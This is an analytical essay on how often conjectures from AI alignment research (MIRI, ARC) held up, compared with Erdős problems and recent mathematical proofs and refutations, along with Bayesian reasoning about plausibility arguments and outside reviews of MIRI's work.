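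The best-known admission of failure concerns MIRI's largely unpublished research directions of 2017, though it is easy to misread as being about agent foundations. Those directions sought foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that the project had "at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. The same update lists Garrabrant's and Kosoy's new frameworks as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year, and includes Demski's revised betting argument against causal decision theory among his highlights.

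Soares was unsure whether the 2017 project had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He attributed the loss of hope partly to the work moving too slowly for a field with a deadline. This outcome would be hard to classify, since even the people responsible could not say whether the underlying idea was wrong.

The update also shows that the data are incomplete. MIRI kept most of its research private by default in those years and warned readers that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. Both tables therefore omit any conjectures in the private research, whether proved or refuted, which could bias the rate in either direction.

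In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. As AI capabilities advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team's results and cited no refuted conjecture. In December, MIRI (2024) gave the same reason for its wider change of course, judging that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Money was probably not the main constraint, because MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years.

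In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision process, and then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. If one of his lines of research stopped around then, that is poor evidence that the mathematics had reached a dead end.

Progress on the problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda has been closer to what MIRI's pessimism about speed implied than to the success rate in the tables. Logical induction achieves most of what Soares and Fallenstein wanted in their two problems on logical uncertainty, so a lenient scorer can code both as answered in spirit. None of the other thirteen has a generally accepted solution. That makes 2 of 15 resolved, or 13 per cent, against 17 of 32 in the tables. Most of the gap arises because the agenda's problems are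 broader. They include how an agent should reason about smarter agents or discover what its operator wants, while many entries in the tables concern one inequality or one pair of programs.

### What the tables over-represent

Searching the archives favors well-documented cases, so the resolved share among these 32 is probably too high. The strict rate may be too low, because a reversal attracts more discussion than a quick confirmation.

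Garrabrant, Critch with his co-authors, and Wentworth with Lorell posed 19 of the 32 conjectures in the record. Eisenstat supplied the decisive argument or construction in 4 of the 17 resolved cases. If he had worked on something else in 2015, the proof-length conjecture might have gone unrefuted for years, and a scorer would have counted that as evidence for it.

Many entries are also linked. The resampling theorem and chainability were both steps towards proving the natural latents conjecture. Duclaux and colleagues settled three entries in one paper, and one of those answers follows directly from another. The intervals of 0.14 to 0.61 and 0.25 to 0.75, however, assume that the twelve cases are independent. If the twelve carry only as much information as six independent ones, two of them successes, the strict interval widens to between 0.10 and 0.71.

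Removing the most questionable cases still leaves both the strict and lenient rates far from zero and one. Without the four natural latents claims, the strict rate is 3 of 8 and the lenient rate is 4 of 8. Without the three disputed refutations, they are 4 of 9 and 6 of 9.

### How long mathematical conjectures last

Mathematics has a much longer record of conjectures, but few people have studied it systematically. In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long conjectures stay open with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times. This method includes conjectures that are still open, which a simple average of resolution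 times would leave out.

The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On this curve, a mathematical conjecture's chance of being settled in the next year does not depend on its age, and about 6 per cent of conjectures are settled within their first ten years. By comparison, nine of the 32 forum entries had an outcome within about a year.

That contrast is very weak evidence about the relative skill of the two groups. Conjectures usually get onto Wikipedia because good mathematicians have failed to settle them for a long time, while the forum entries include a claim that its own author refuted within weeks. Bergal lists further distortions: people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, harder problems may become better known, and there are few data for the longest survival times. The analysis does not separate proofs from disproofs,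 so it gives no success rate.

### Proved and disproved Erdős problems

The problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed throughout his life are closer to the kind of list needed for scoring. He published many of them in papers and sent others in letters, often with prize money attached (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Thomas Bloom and Terence Tao maintain a database of them. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) gives the database's contents as of 17 October 2026, and the table compares these with the 21 forum claims.

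| | Forum claims | Erdős problems |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 4 | 336 |
| Disproved | 8, of which 2 later repaired | 139 |
| Otherwise solved | 0 | 101 |
| Unresolved | 9 | 645 |
| Proved, as a share of proved and disproved | 33% | 71% |
| The same share if all unresolved ones are false, or all true | 19% to 62% | 30% to 88% |

Strict coding is fairer for this comparison because a disproved problem does not count as proved when someone finds a true variant. The strict interval for the forum claims ends at 0.61, below the Erdős figure, while the lenient interval includes that figure. Taken at face value, the strict result means the forum researchers were right less often, but the last row shows how much the comparison depends on the unresolved cases. The two ranges overlap so much that both groups could have the same underlying rate.

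The two lists differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Many of Erdős's problems are questions, so "proved" does not always mean that he guessed right. He also stated most of them precisely enough for anyone to work on, and he had decades of practice at choosing them. Some of the forum claims failed within days, and a mathematician with such an idea might have refuted it privately and never mentioned it.

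Even the Erdős codes involve judgement. In a Lean community (2026) chat, Bloom said that deciding when many of the problems count as solved is "somewhat of a matter of taste". His example was a statement proved for all large integers, which leaves a finite computation that is possible in principle. The proved share also depends on how a scorer treats the 101 problems in the "otherwise solved" row. It would fall from 71 to 58 per cent if they all counted as disproved, and rise to 76 per cent if they all counted as proved.

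The base rate is also changing, with the resolved share rising from 35.5 to 47.2 per cent between September 2025 and October 2026, according to Willems. The database's editors marked 177 existing problems as resolved and added 54 that already had solutions. They also reversed six earlier decisions and removed one resolved problem, for a net gain of 224 resolved problems. These dates are when the database changed, which may be long after a problem was proved. AI systems did some of the mathematical work. Quanta Magazine reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

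The problems resolved so far may not resemble the 645 that remain open. If false statements are easier to settle because one counterexample is enough, the open problems contain a larger share of true statements than the resolved ones do. If true statements are easier to settle because mathematicians mostly look for proofs, the open problems contain a smaller share. The totals are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

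### Recent proofs and refutations

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, turned out to be true. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what amounts to a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate, and most number theorists had long expected him to be right. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude, together with a version for the proof checker Lean that runs to about 17 million lines of code. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations endorsed the proof the next day.

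Confidence in the bunkbed conjecture was at least as high, but the conjecture was false. It concerns a network with an identical copy above it, like the upper bunk of a bed, and vertical posts joining some points to their twins. The conjecture was that if connections are deleted at random, a point on the lower bunk is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on its own bunk as to that point's twin above. Igor Pak, one of the mathematicians who refuted it, wrote that others were "completely absolutely sure" it was true, according to IFLScience's *Maths Bunkbed Conjecture Has Been Proven False After 40 Years*.

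Pak's team first tried all small networks and then machine learning, but neither produced a counterexample. They then used theory to build one, adapting an example that Lawrence Hollom had found for a related version of the conjecture. Their counterexample has 7,222 points and 14,422 connections. In it, the path to the upper bunk is more likely by about 1 part in 10^6,500 (UCLA Mathematics news item), a difference too small for any simulation to have detected.

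Opinion was less settled about the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, which concerns routing flows through networks. It had been open for about 30 years when ChatGPT produced a counterexample. A mathematician quoted in the forum thread *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* had spent many weeks trying both to prove and to disprove it, and thought that almost every expert on network flows had considered it. A counterexample has also disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which gave a simple condition for a polynomial map to have a polynomial inverse and was notorious for attempted proofs with hidden errors.

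A false conjecture can survive a thorough search. Merzon and Smirnov's conjecture about Schubert polynomials, which encode geometric information in algebraic form, stood for ten years before David Anderson, Greta Panova and Leonid Petrov disproved it in 2026. Automated systems had already failed to find a counterexample. According to the University of Virginia's *Mathematicians Outperform AI in Solving a Combinatorics Problem* (2026), the first counterexample occurs at n = 17, just beyond the reach of earlier exhaustive searches.

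For matrix multiplication, the expected answer was wrong, although the evidence had seemed to point steadily towards it. The exponent ω is the smallest number such that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. The schoolbook method gives an upper bound of 3, which Volker Strassen lowered to about 2.81 in 1969 and others had lowered to about 2.371 by 2024. The product has n² entries, so ω cannot be below 2, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) says that many researchers expected exactly 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable, which *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that nothing lower is possible.

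The expectation of 2 had rested on falling upper bounds. Lower bounds had barely moved, and the best of them showed only that multiplication needs at least a constant times n² operations. Maier suggests that the true value explains why decades of methods had stalled near 2.37.

Of these six cases, one was a proof, four were refutations, and one was a wrong expectation about a number. Taken as a sample, they would put the share of true conjectures at about 17 per cent, compared with 71 per cent in the Erdős database. The difference arises because refutations are more likely to become news. A counterexample to a moderately well-known conjecture that everyone believed is a surprise, so news of it spreads quickly, while a proof attracts little attention. A proof would make comparable headlines only if the conjecture were among the most famous, such as Riemann's.

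Famous conjectures are also a poor match for forum posts because decades of attempts had already ruled out easy counterexamples. A closer match is a hypothesis from a paper for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis was that certain polynomials can always be decomposed in a standard way without the coefficients growing too large. Jin (2026), in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, gave a counterexample by the end of May, and the core idea came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Specialists had proposed the hypothesis because it would have been useful, and it failed quickly once somebody tried to disprove it. Journals and conference papers contain many hypotheses of this kind, but no list records all their outcomes, so nobody knows what share hold up.

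## How much weight to give a plausibility argument

Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, observes that mathematicians often speak of evidence short of proof as confirming a conjecture. Someone who reads a new claim on a forum can use Bayes' rule to work out how much such evidence should change their confidence in it. They multiply the odds they gave the claim before seeing the evidence by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

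The strict count of four proofs among twelve resolved claims gives a forum claim starting odds of 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. An Erdős problem would start at about 2.4 to 1. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false moves the forum claim to even odds and the Erdős problem to nearly 5 to 1. The choice of starting odds can therefore matter as much as the evidence.

A mathematical claim is already true or false, but Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, suggests that a probability given to it describes a class to which the claim belongs. For example, about 7 per cent of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so 7 per cent is a sensible probability that a number picked from that range by an arbitrary rule is prime, until somebody checks it. Choosing the class for a conjecture is harder. Two of the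 three resolved claims about programs that read each other's code held up, but three cases are too few to justify higher starting odds for claims of that kind.

The starting odds of 1 to 2 also reflect some supporting evidence, because a third of the twelve claims held up and most of the twelve had an analogy or a failed search behind them. A new claim with similar support should therefore stay near 1 to 2. Only unusually good support should raise those odds, and a claim with no argument behind it should start lower.

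### Analogies, counts and small cases

In 1954 George Pólya described how a claim becomes more credible when somebody proves an analogous one. He tentatively suggested that both may follow from a more general statement, an idea Gowers takes up. Suppose a new claim and its analogue each have a one-third probability of being true. There is a one-in-five chance that a common reason makes both true, and without one, each is independently true with probability one-sixth. A proof of the analogue then raises the new claim's probability to two-thirds, and a refutation lowers it to one-sixth. If the chance of a common reason is one in twenty and both claims still start at one-third, a proof of the analogue raises the new claim's probability to about 40 per cent.

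The main task is therefore to judge whether the reason one result holds also applies to the other. Slepnev's argument about cooperating programs followed the proof of Löb's theorem almost line by line, so the same reason very likely applied to both. The resampling theorem, by contrast, holds for two measures of error but fails for the intended one.

A heuristic count estimates how many examples of something there would be if the objects involved were distributed at random. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. If primes fall at random with their known density, a crude count gives roughly 19,000 ways to write 10,000,000 as such a sum. Finding one is almost no evidence for the conjecture, because 10,000,000 would have one even if the conjecture failed for some other number. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18,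 but Gowers is more impressed by tables of how many such sums each even number has. The tables agree closely with a refined count, which predicts, for instance, that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many as other even numbers, and a wrong model of the primes would probably not have matched them so well.

Small cases can mislead even when the pattern looks perfect. Straight lines joining every pair of n points on a circle, with no three lines crossing at one point inside, cut the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions as n goes from 1 to 5. This doubling can't continue, because a short argument shows that there are never more than n⁴ regions, and repeated doubling passes n⁴ at n = 18. The simplest formula left is the one polynomial of degree four that fits all five values, and it predicts 31 regions for six points.

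Gowers uses this prediction to show how a test result should change one's confidence. Before the test, he gives a formula of this kind a 75 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 1, and supposes that 31 would have come up one time in six if there were no such formula. The answer is 31, so the odds rise to 18 to 1. One further case is therefore good evidence when it tests a precise prediction, even though the five earlier cases fit both the right formula and the wrong one.

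The next table applies the method to a hypothetical forum claim. Its percentages are illustrative because nobody has measured them for this field.

| Support | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of an analogous claim | 67% | 17% | 4 |
| Favourable heuristic count | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Agreement in the small cases checked | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |
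| Failed three-day search for counterexamples | 100% | 50% | 2 |

Multiplying all four factors turns starting odds of 1 to 2 into 15 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent. This is too optimistic. If the claims behind the base rate typically had an analogy and a failed search too, the starting odds already include those two factors, and leaving them out gives only 65 per cent. The remaining factors may overlap as well, since a heuristic count and a handful of small cases can miss the same unusual structure.

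### Where searches fail to look

If a false claim would survive a three-day search for counterexamples half the time, survival only doubles the odds that the claim is true. Surviving ten such searches would multiply the odds by 1,024 if the searches were independent, but people tend to look in the same places. If 40 per cent of false claims have counterexamples only where nobody looks, and a search misses one in six of the others, a false claim still has a 50 per cent chance of surviving one search, but further searches add very little evidence.

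| Failed searches | Probability of the claim if searches are independent | Probability if 40% of false claims are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 55% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56% |

Given the record, the last column seems more realistic. The counterexample the workshop missed was an agent whose code refers to proofs about that agent, and the resampling theorem fails badly only when certain probabilities are tiny. Either kind of counterexample is easy to write down once someone thinks of it, but random sampling is very unlikely to produce one.

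A report of a failed search is therefore much stronger evidence if it lists the kinds of example the searchers tried. For a claim about agents that reason by proof, they should have tried sentences that refer to their own provability. For an inequality, they should have pushed some probabilities towards zero. If a search aimed at the kinds of example that earlier searches neglected would find three-quarters of the counterexamples there, its failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. After ten ordinary searches have failed, this would raise the claim's probability from 56 to 83 per cent.

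A strong AI system can provide such a search, but only if it looks where earlier searches did not, rather than just repeating them faster. ChatGPT refuted the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, but automated searches missed the counterexample to Merzon and Smirnov's conjecture. An AI system's failure to refute a claim is also weaker evidence for the claim if the system was trying to prove it too. If a system would refute three-quarters of the remaining false claims and prove 60 per cent of the true ones, finding neither a proof nor a refutation raises the odds that a claim is true by a factor of only 1.6 (0.4 divided by 0.25), because the system would have proved many of the true claims. If it would prove 80 per cent of the true claims, finding neither would count slightly against the conjecture. So as AI systems get better at proving claims, the lack of a refutation will be weaker evidence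 for a claim that stays open after a serious attempt.

### Reasons and coincidences

We have so far treated plausibility arguments as weak clues, but mathematicians are nearly certain of some statements they cannot prove. For example, they believe that π is a normal number, meaning roughly that every sequence of digits appears in it as often as it would in random digits. Gowers explains this confidence with a "no-coincidence principle", which says that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias in its digits. Nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits, but none has been found in 62.8 trillion.

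He discusses the obvious objection that a pattern can last for a while and then stop. The number e^(π√163) begins 262537412640768743.999999999999, and anyone who stopped there would conclude that it was a whole number, but the next digits are 25. It comes so close because it is the sum of 640,320³, 744 and some extremely small terms. For π to fail to be normal, however, a pattern would have to begin after trillions of digits without one, and it is much harder to think of a reason for that.

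On this account, judging whether a claim is true means judging whether a certain kind of reason exists. This also explains why Gowers was less sure of the Riemann hypothesis, to which he gave at least a 90 per cent chance. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which settles into its typical behaviour very slowly, so a reason for a distant counterexample was conceivable. Levent Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis, in November 2026, but one success at 90 per cent is little evidence of how reliable such judgements are.

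### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, examine the assumption behind most heuristic counts. When nothing is known about how two events are related, one estimates the chance of both by multiplying their separate chances. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N, and infinitely many in total. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of the two numbers is always even. The method gives both predictions a probability of 1. A probability calculated this way accounts for bad luck but not for a connection that nobody has noticed, so one should never use it directly as one's confidence in a claim.

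One equation shows the method at its best. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. There are about N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N, and the share of numbers near N⁴ that are fourth powers is proportional to 1/N³. The two factors cancel, so each doubling of N should bring about the same small number of new solutions. The count therefore predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

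95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Small cases would have supported Euler here, and the heuristic count was right.

The same count gives the wrong answer for a³ + b³ = c³. There are about N² ways to choose a and b, and the share of numbers near N³ that are cubes is proportional to 1/N², so again there should be infinitely many solutions. Christiano and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and about a 5 per cent chance of none. In fact, there are no solutions of any size. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so without small solutions there can't be large ones. The count is wrong because it treats the chances of a solution at different sizes as independent.

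Christiano and colleagues think the cubic case is unusual and the simple count is normally right. They also estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 per cent of the unsolved problems in number theory that Wikipedia lists. But they made both "predictions" long after mathematicians knew the answers, and the listed problems were unsolved, so neither the predictions nor the estimate gives a success rate. They warn against taking the 75 per cent too seriously, because without exact rules for a valid argument it is easy to find one for a conclusion one already believes.

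These ideas help less with the claims on alignment forums. Gowers invented a variant of Goldbach's conjecture that shows why. In his variant, no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is the sum of two primes, but every other even number greater than 2 is. This agrees with all the calculations so far, since the numbers it excludes are far larger than any that people have checked. Yet nobody believes it, because it would be false without any coincidence if the primes just went on behaving as they always have.

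Many forum claims fail the same test because they concern every agent or every probability distribution, so someone can try to design a counterexample. Eisenstat deliberately connected his agent to the consistency of arithmetic, so presuming the two are independent would be a mistake. The no-coincidence principle gives strong reason to believe that π is normal, but very little reason to believe that no one can construct a counterexample to a claim of this kind.

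### From triangles to reversible circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, has tried to turn Gowers's principle into a statement that could be true or false. Its researchers started with a network of three groups of n points, in which each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1/√n. For n = 10,000, such a network has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence.

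The researchers wanted a fast checker that reads the network together with a hint. For every network with such an excess of triangles, some hint should make the checker accept, but for almost all random networks no hint should. The checker's running time could grow only in proportion to the size of the network, since with more time it could count the triangles. Such a checker exists, but the researchers found the reason uninteresting because the setting was too simple to contain the kinds of structure they cared about. They got the same result for larger polygons and moved on to circuits, which turn one string of bits into another through simple gates.

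The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes two rejected versions of its conjecture. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit output 1 on every input. This is unsurprising, because many natural kinds of random circuit always output 1 or always output 0. A checker could also succeed without any hint by trying a few random inputs. In the second, the coincidence was that a circuit mapping 2n bits to n bits never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer worked, but random circuits still did not behave like random functions.

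The version they kept uses reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. The circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle of all the bit strings, each of these would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output of the forbidden kind. Treating them as independent gives the probability of property P as

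(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding, and the probability that none of them succeeds is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits still have this property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some polynomial-length hint for every circuit with property P, but accepts no such hint for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits. The hint does not have to be a proof. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern, its chance of having property P is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The checker therefore has to accept this behaviour as a possible reason for P, even though some circuits that behave this way do not have P.

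If the second condition covered 100 per cent of circuits instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a search problem has no solution, some short certificate shows this. Most complexity theorists, and the conjecture's proponents, think NP = coNP is false. Exempting 1 per cent of circuits makes the checker's task much easier, because it only has to detect some structure that might produce the property.

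ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023. As of late 2026 there is no known proof or refutation, ARC's researchers have not worked on it directly for some time, and it may never be resolved. The researchers suspect that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, since nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by pure luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, whose author leans towards thinking the conjecture false, points out that a refutation would show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ, so it should be very hard to find. The conjecture should be coded "open", though a later scorer may well have to change that to "abandoned" without learning anything about whether it was true.

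### What ARC builds on it

ARC's researchers say their belief in the conjecture is part of why they believe in the whole agenda. A trained neural network performs well on its training data, which a random one almost never does. If every surprising property of a computation has a reason, then this one does too, and ARC hopes to use such reasons to predict when a model will behave dangerously. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC accepts that a refutation of the conjecture might lead it to doubt that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction.

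In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) separates the bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is "very likely", from the bet that finding them for neural networks is practical, to which he gives "less than 50-50" odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. Even a proof of the conjecture would leave the second, riskier bet unsettled, because it would show that an explanation exists without showing how to find it. Finding one may be infeasible in some cases, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the hope of avoiding this problem by watching structure form during training, but admits that ARC does not fully understand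 a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure there "a huge red flag".

Sceptics doubt the first bet as well. One argued that some patterns hold up to enormous numbers before they fail, and that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Mathematics contains so many statements, the sceptic said, that it would be very surprising if every outrageous coincidence had a short reason. ARC's researchers answered that the reason could be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. The sceptic replied that any system of heuristic arguments would also miss some cases, and that most truths about simple programs, such as that one stops after exactly 100 steps, can be explained only by running the program.

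The researchers agree about programs of that kind, but they do not count them as outrageous. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 programs, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will do so by chance. The principle applies only when a property is so improbable that none of the available circuits should have it by chance. A probability of e^(−2^n) is small enough.

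When a reader asked why a typical circuit with property P should have a short explanation, one of the researchers cited experiments in which small circuits with the property had very obvious structure. This kind of support deserves a factor only a little above 1, since a small circuit has little room for non-obvious structure. For large circuits, the researcher relied mainly on Gowers's intuition, which the conjecture was meant to test.

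The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since put most of its effort into a more concrete idea, the "matching sampling principle". *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, presents it as a conjecture that whatever one can estimate by running a system on random inputs, one can estimate at least as well by analysing its structure. Researchers can test the conjecture on one type of network at a time. They already have a method that beats sampling, on average, for simple networks with random weights, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve on it. Trained networks are harder because training gives them the kind of structure that one ignores by presuming independence.

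## What the record says about research taste

Researchers use the word "taste" for the judgement that guides them before they have a proof. It covers three abilities, and a researcher can have one without the others: guessing which claims are true, choosing questions that will be informative whatever the answer, and choosing questions that matter for safe AI. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) wrote that MIRI's choice of problems was "very much a question of mathematical intuition". He hoped outsiders would find this intuition easier to judge once MIRI had a track record of solving problems or failing to.

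### Guessing which claims are true

Only a third of the resolved claims held up, so someone who bet against every one would have been right more often than wrong. That does not prove the authors had poor judgement, because a fair test would also have to include the claims they considered and rejected, which they rarely posted.

In these seven cases, confident claims held up no more often than tentative ones. Wentworth and Lorell published a full proof of their resampling theorem, Critch and colleagues set the claim about DIMCID as an "easy" exercise, and Eisenstat expected to strengthen his counterexample without trouble. Of these, only Eisenstat was right. The other four predictions were more tentative. Slepnev's about cooperating programs and Gillen and Harwood's about natural latents were right, but LaVictoire's revived conjecture and Lorell's guess at a constant were wrong.

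Most participants in the 2015 workshop correctly doubted the proof-length conjecture, but they dropped their doubts when their search for counterexamples failed. This is only one case, but it suggests writing down first impressions before starting a search.

### The people who find counterexamples

Eight claims failed, counting the two that researchers later repaired. In six cases, someone other than the author found the problem. In the other two, an author found it. Garrabrant found the flaw in the Solomonoff-style method, and Lorell refuted the general chainability conjecture.

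Eisenstat's name comes up most often, both for refuting claims and for showing that something is possible. The two tasks are similar because each required him to build an example with certain properties. He built an agent to refute a claim about all agents, and a prior to answer Demski's question about updating on proofs.

Researchers often already had the construction they needed but had not seen what it could do. Eisenstat's prior reinterprets Demski's own earlier method, and Demski wrote in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, "Why didn't I think of that?" Fallenstein had posted a construction before anyone noticed that it was a counterexample to the proof-length conjecture.

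### What the refutations taught

| Claim that failed | What came of it |
|---|---|
| A much shorter proof marks a legitimate counterfactual | Troll Bridge, a test for later theories of counterfactuals |
| A time-limited Solomonoff method passes the Benford test | A different algorithm that passes, and later logical induction |
| Bayesian updating on proofs converges, at best, for well-chosen orders | A prior that no adversary can push arbitrarily far, though attempts to add learning stalled |
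| One updateless agent is best on every fair problem | A theorem comparing the agent with a known rival |
| Resampling conserves redundancy | A similar theorem for another measure of error |
| DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate | The answer to one of the open problems of 2022 |
| Any set of the natural latent conditions is chainable | Little so far |
| The best constant in Lorell's theorem is about 1.838 | Little so far |

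The first refutation had the longest influence. *Troll Bridge* says the problem was originally a reply to proof-length counterfactuals, but also causes trouble for agents that explore at random. The post compares it to the "smoking lesion", an older puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that its logic is faulty. Eisenstat presented the problem as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that includes any theory with a separate notion of counterfactuals. Demski writes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he was sceptical of this argument for a long time, but his own 2021 proposal was causal in this broad sense.

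Hindsight makes this list look better than it should, since people can find a lesson in almost any failure. Saying beforehand what people would learn from a refutation is more impressive. LaVictoire did so in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, hoping that a counterexample would be enlightening. The counterexample he got used the same backward inference as the first, so it mainly showed that stronger axioms would not remove the fault.

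Eliezer Yudkowsky defended failed proposals in comments that Soares reproduces. His example was Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference, a way to stop an agent from caring whether people change its goals. The proposal "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky counted it as progress because it made the problem clear to others. He also expected usable safety techniques to have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have found themselves. Eisenstat's prior fits that description. But if failed proposals count as progress and easy results count as success, it is hard to say what would count as a bad choice of problem.

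### Outside judgements of relevance

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, arranged an outside review of MIRI's work in 2016. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by its newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part. Daniel Dewey, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. Only Dewey and Paul Christiano reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

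The reviewers generally found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most of the advisers doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's relevance "particularly tentative". It gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

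Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) show that experts disagreed even about how hard the mathematics was. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results on delayed feedback in "a day or two". Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. The second reviewer also found gaps in the proofs. Jessica Taylor later published clarifications.

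The reviewers were most impressed by a paper in which Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar made a proof assistant reason about its own proofs. An outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Yet when advisers rated how promising the paper was as safety research, one called it "fairly typical" and another "less promising than usual".

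Soares had written down probabilities that reviewers would find each paper good, bad or "meh". He gave the proof-assistant paper only a 10 per cent chance of "good" from an outside reviewer, and said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws in any paper. The five public outside reviews did not use his labels, but they can reasonably be coded as one good, two meh and two bad. On that coding, the squared errors in his forecasts, summed over the three verdicts, averaged 0.66 per review, barely better than the 0.67 he would have scored by giving each verdict a one-third chance. He was better at predicting the reviewers' reasons, including the complaint that the delayed-feedback paper ignored standard simplifications.

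He was also right that the papers on uniform coherence and delayed feedback were interesting for how they fitted together, which led to logical induction. In 2017 a leading machine learning researcher reviewed that result very positively, which helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

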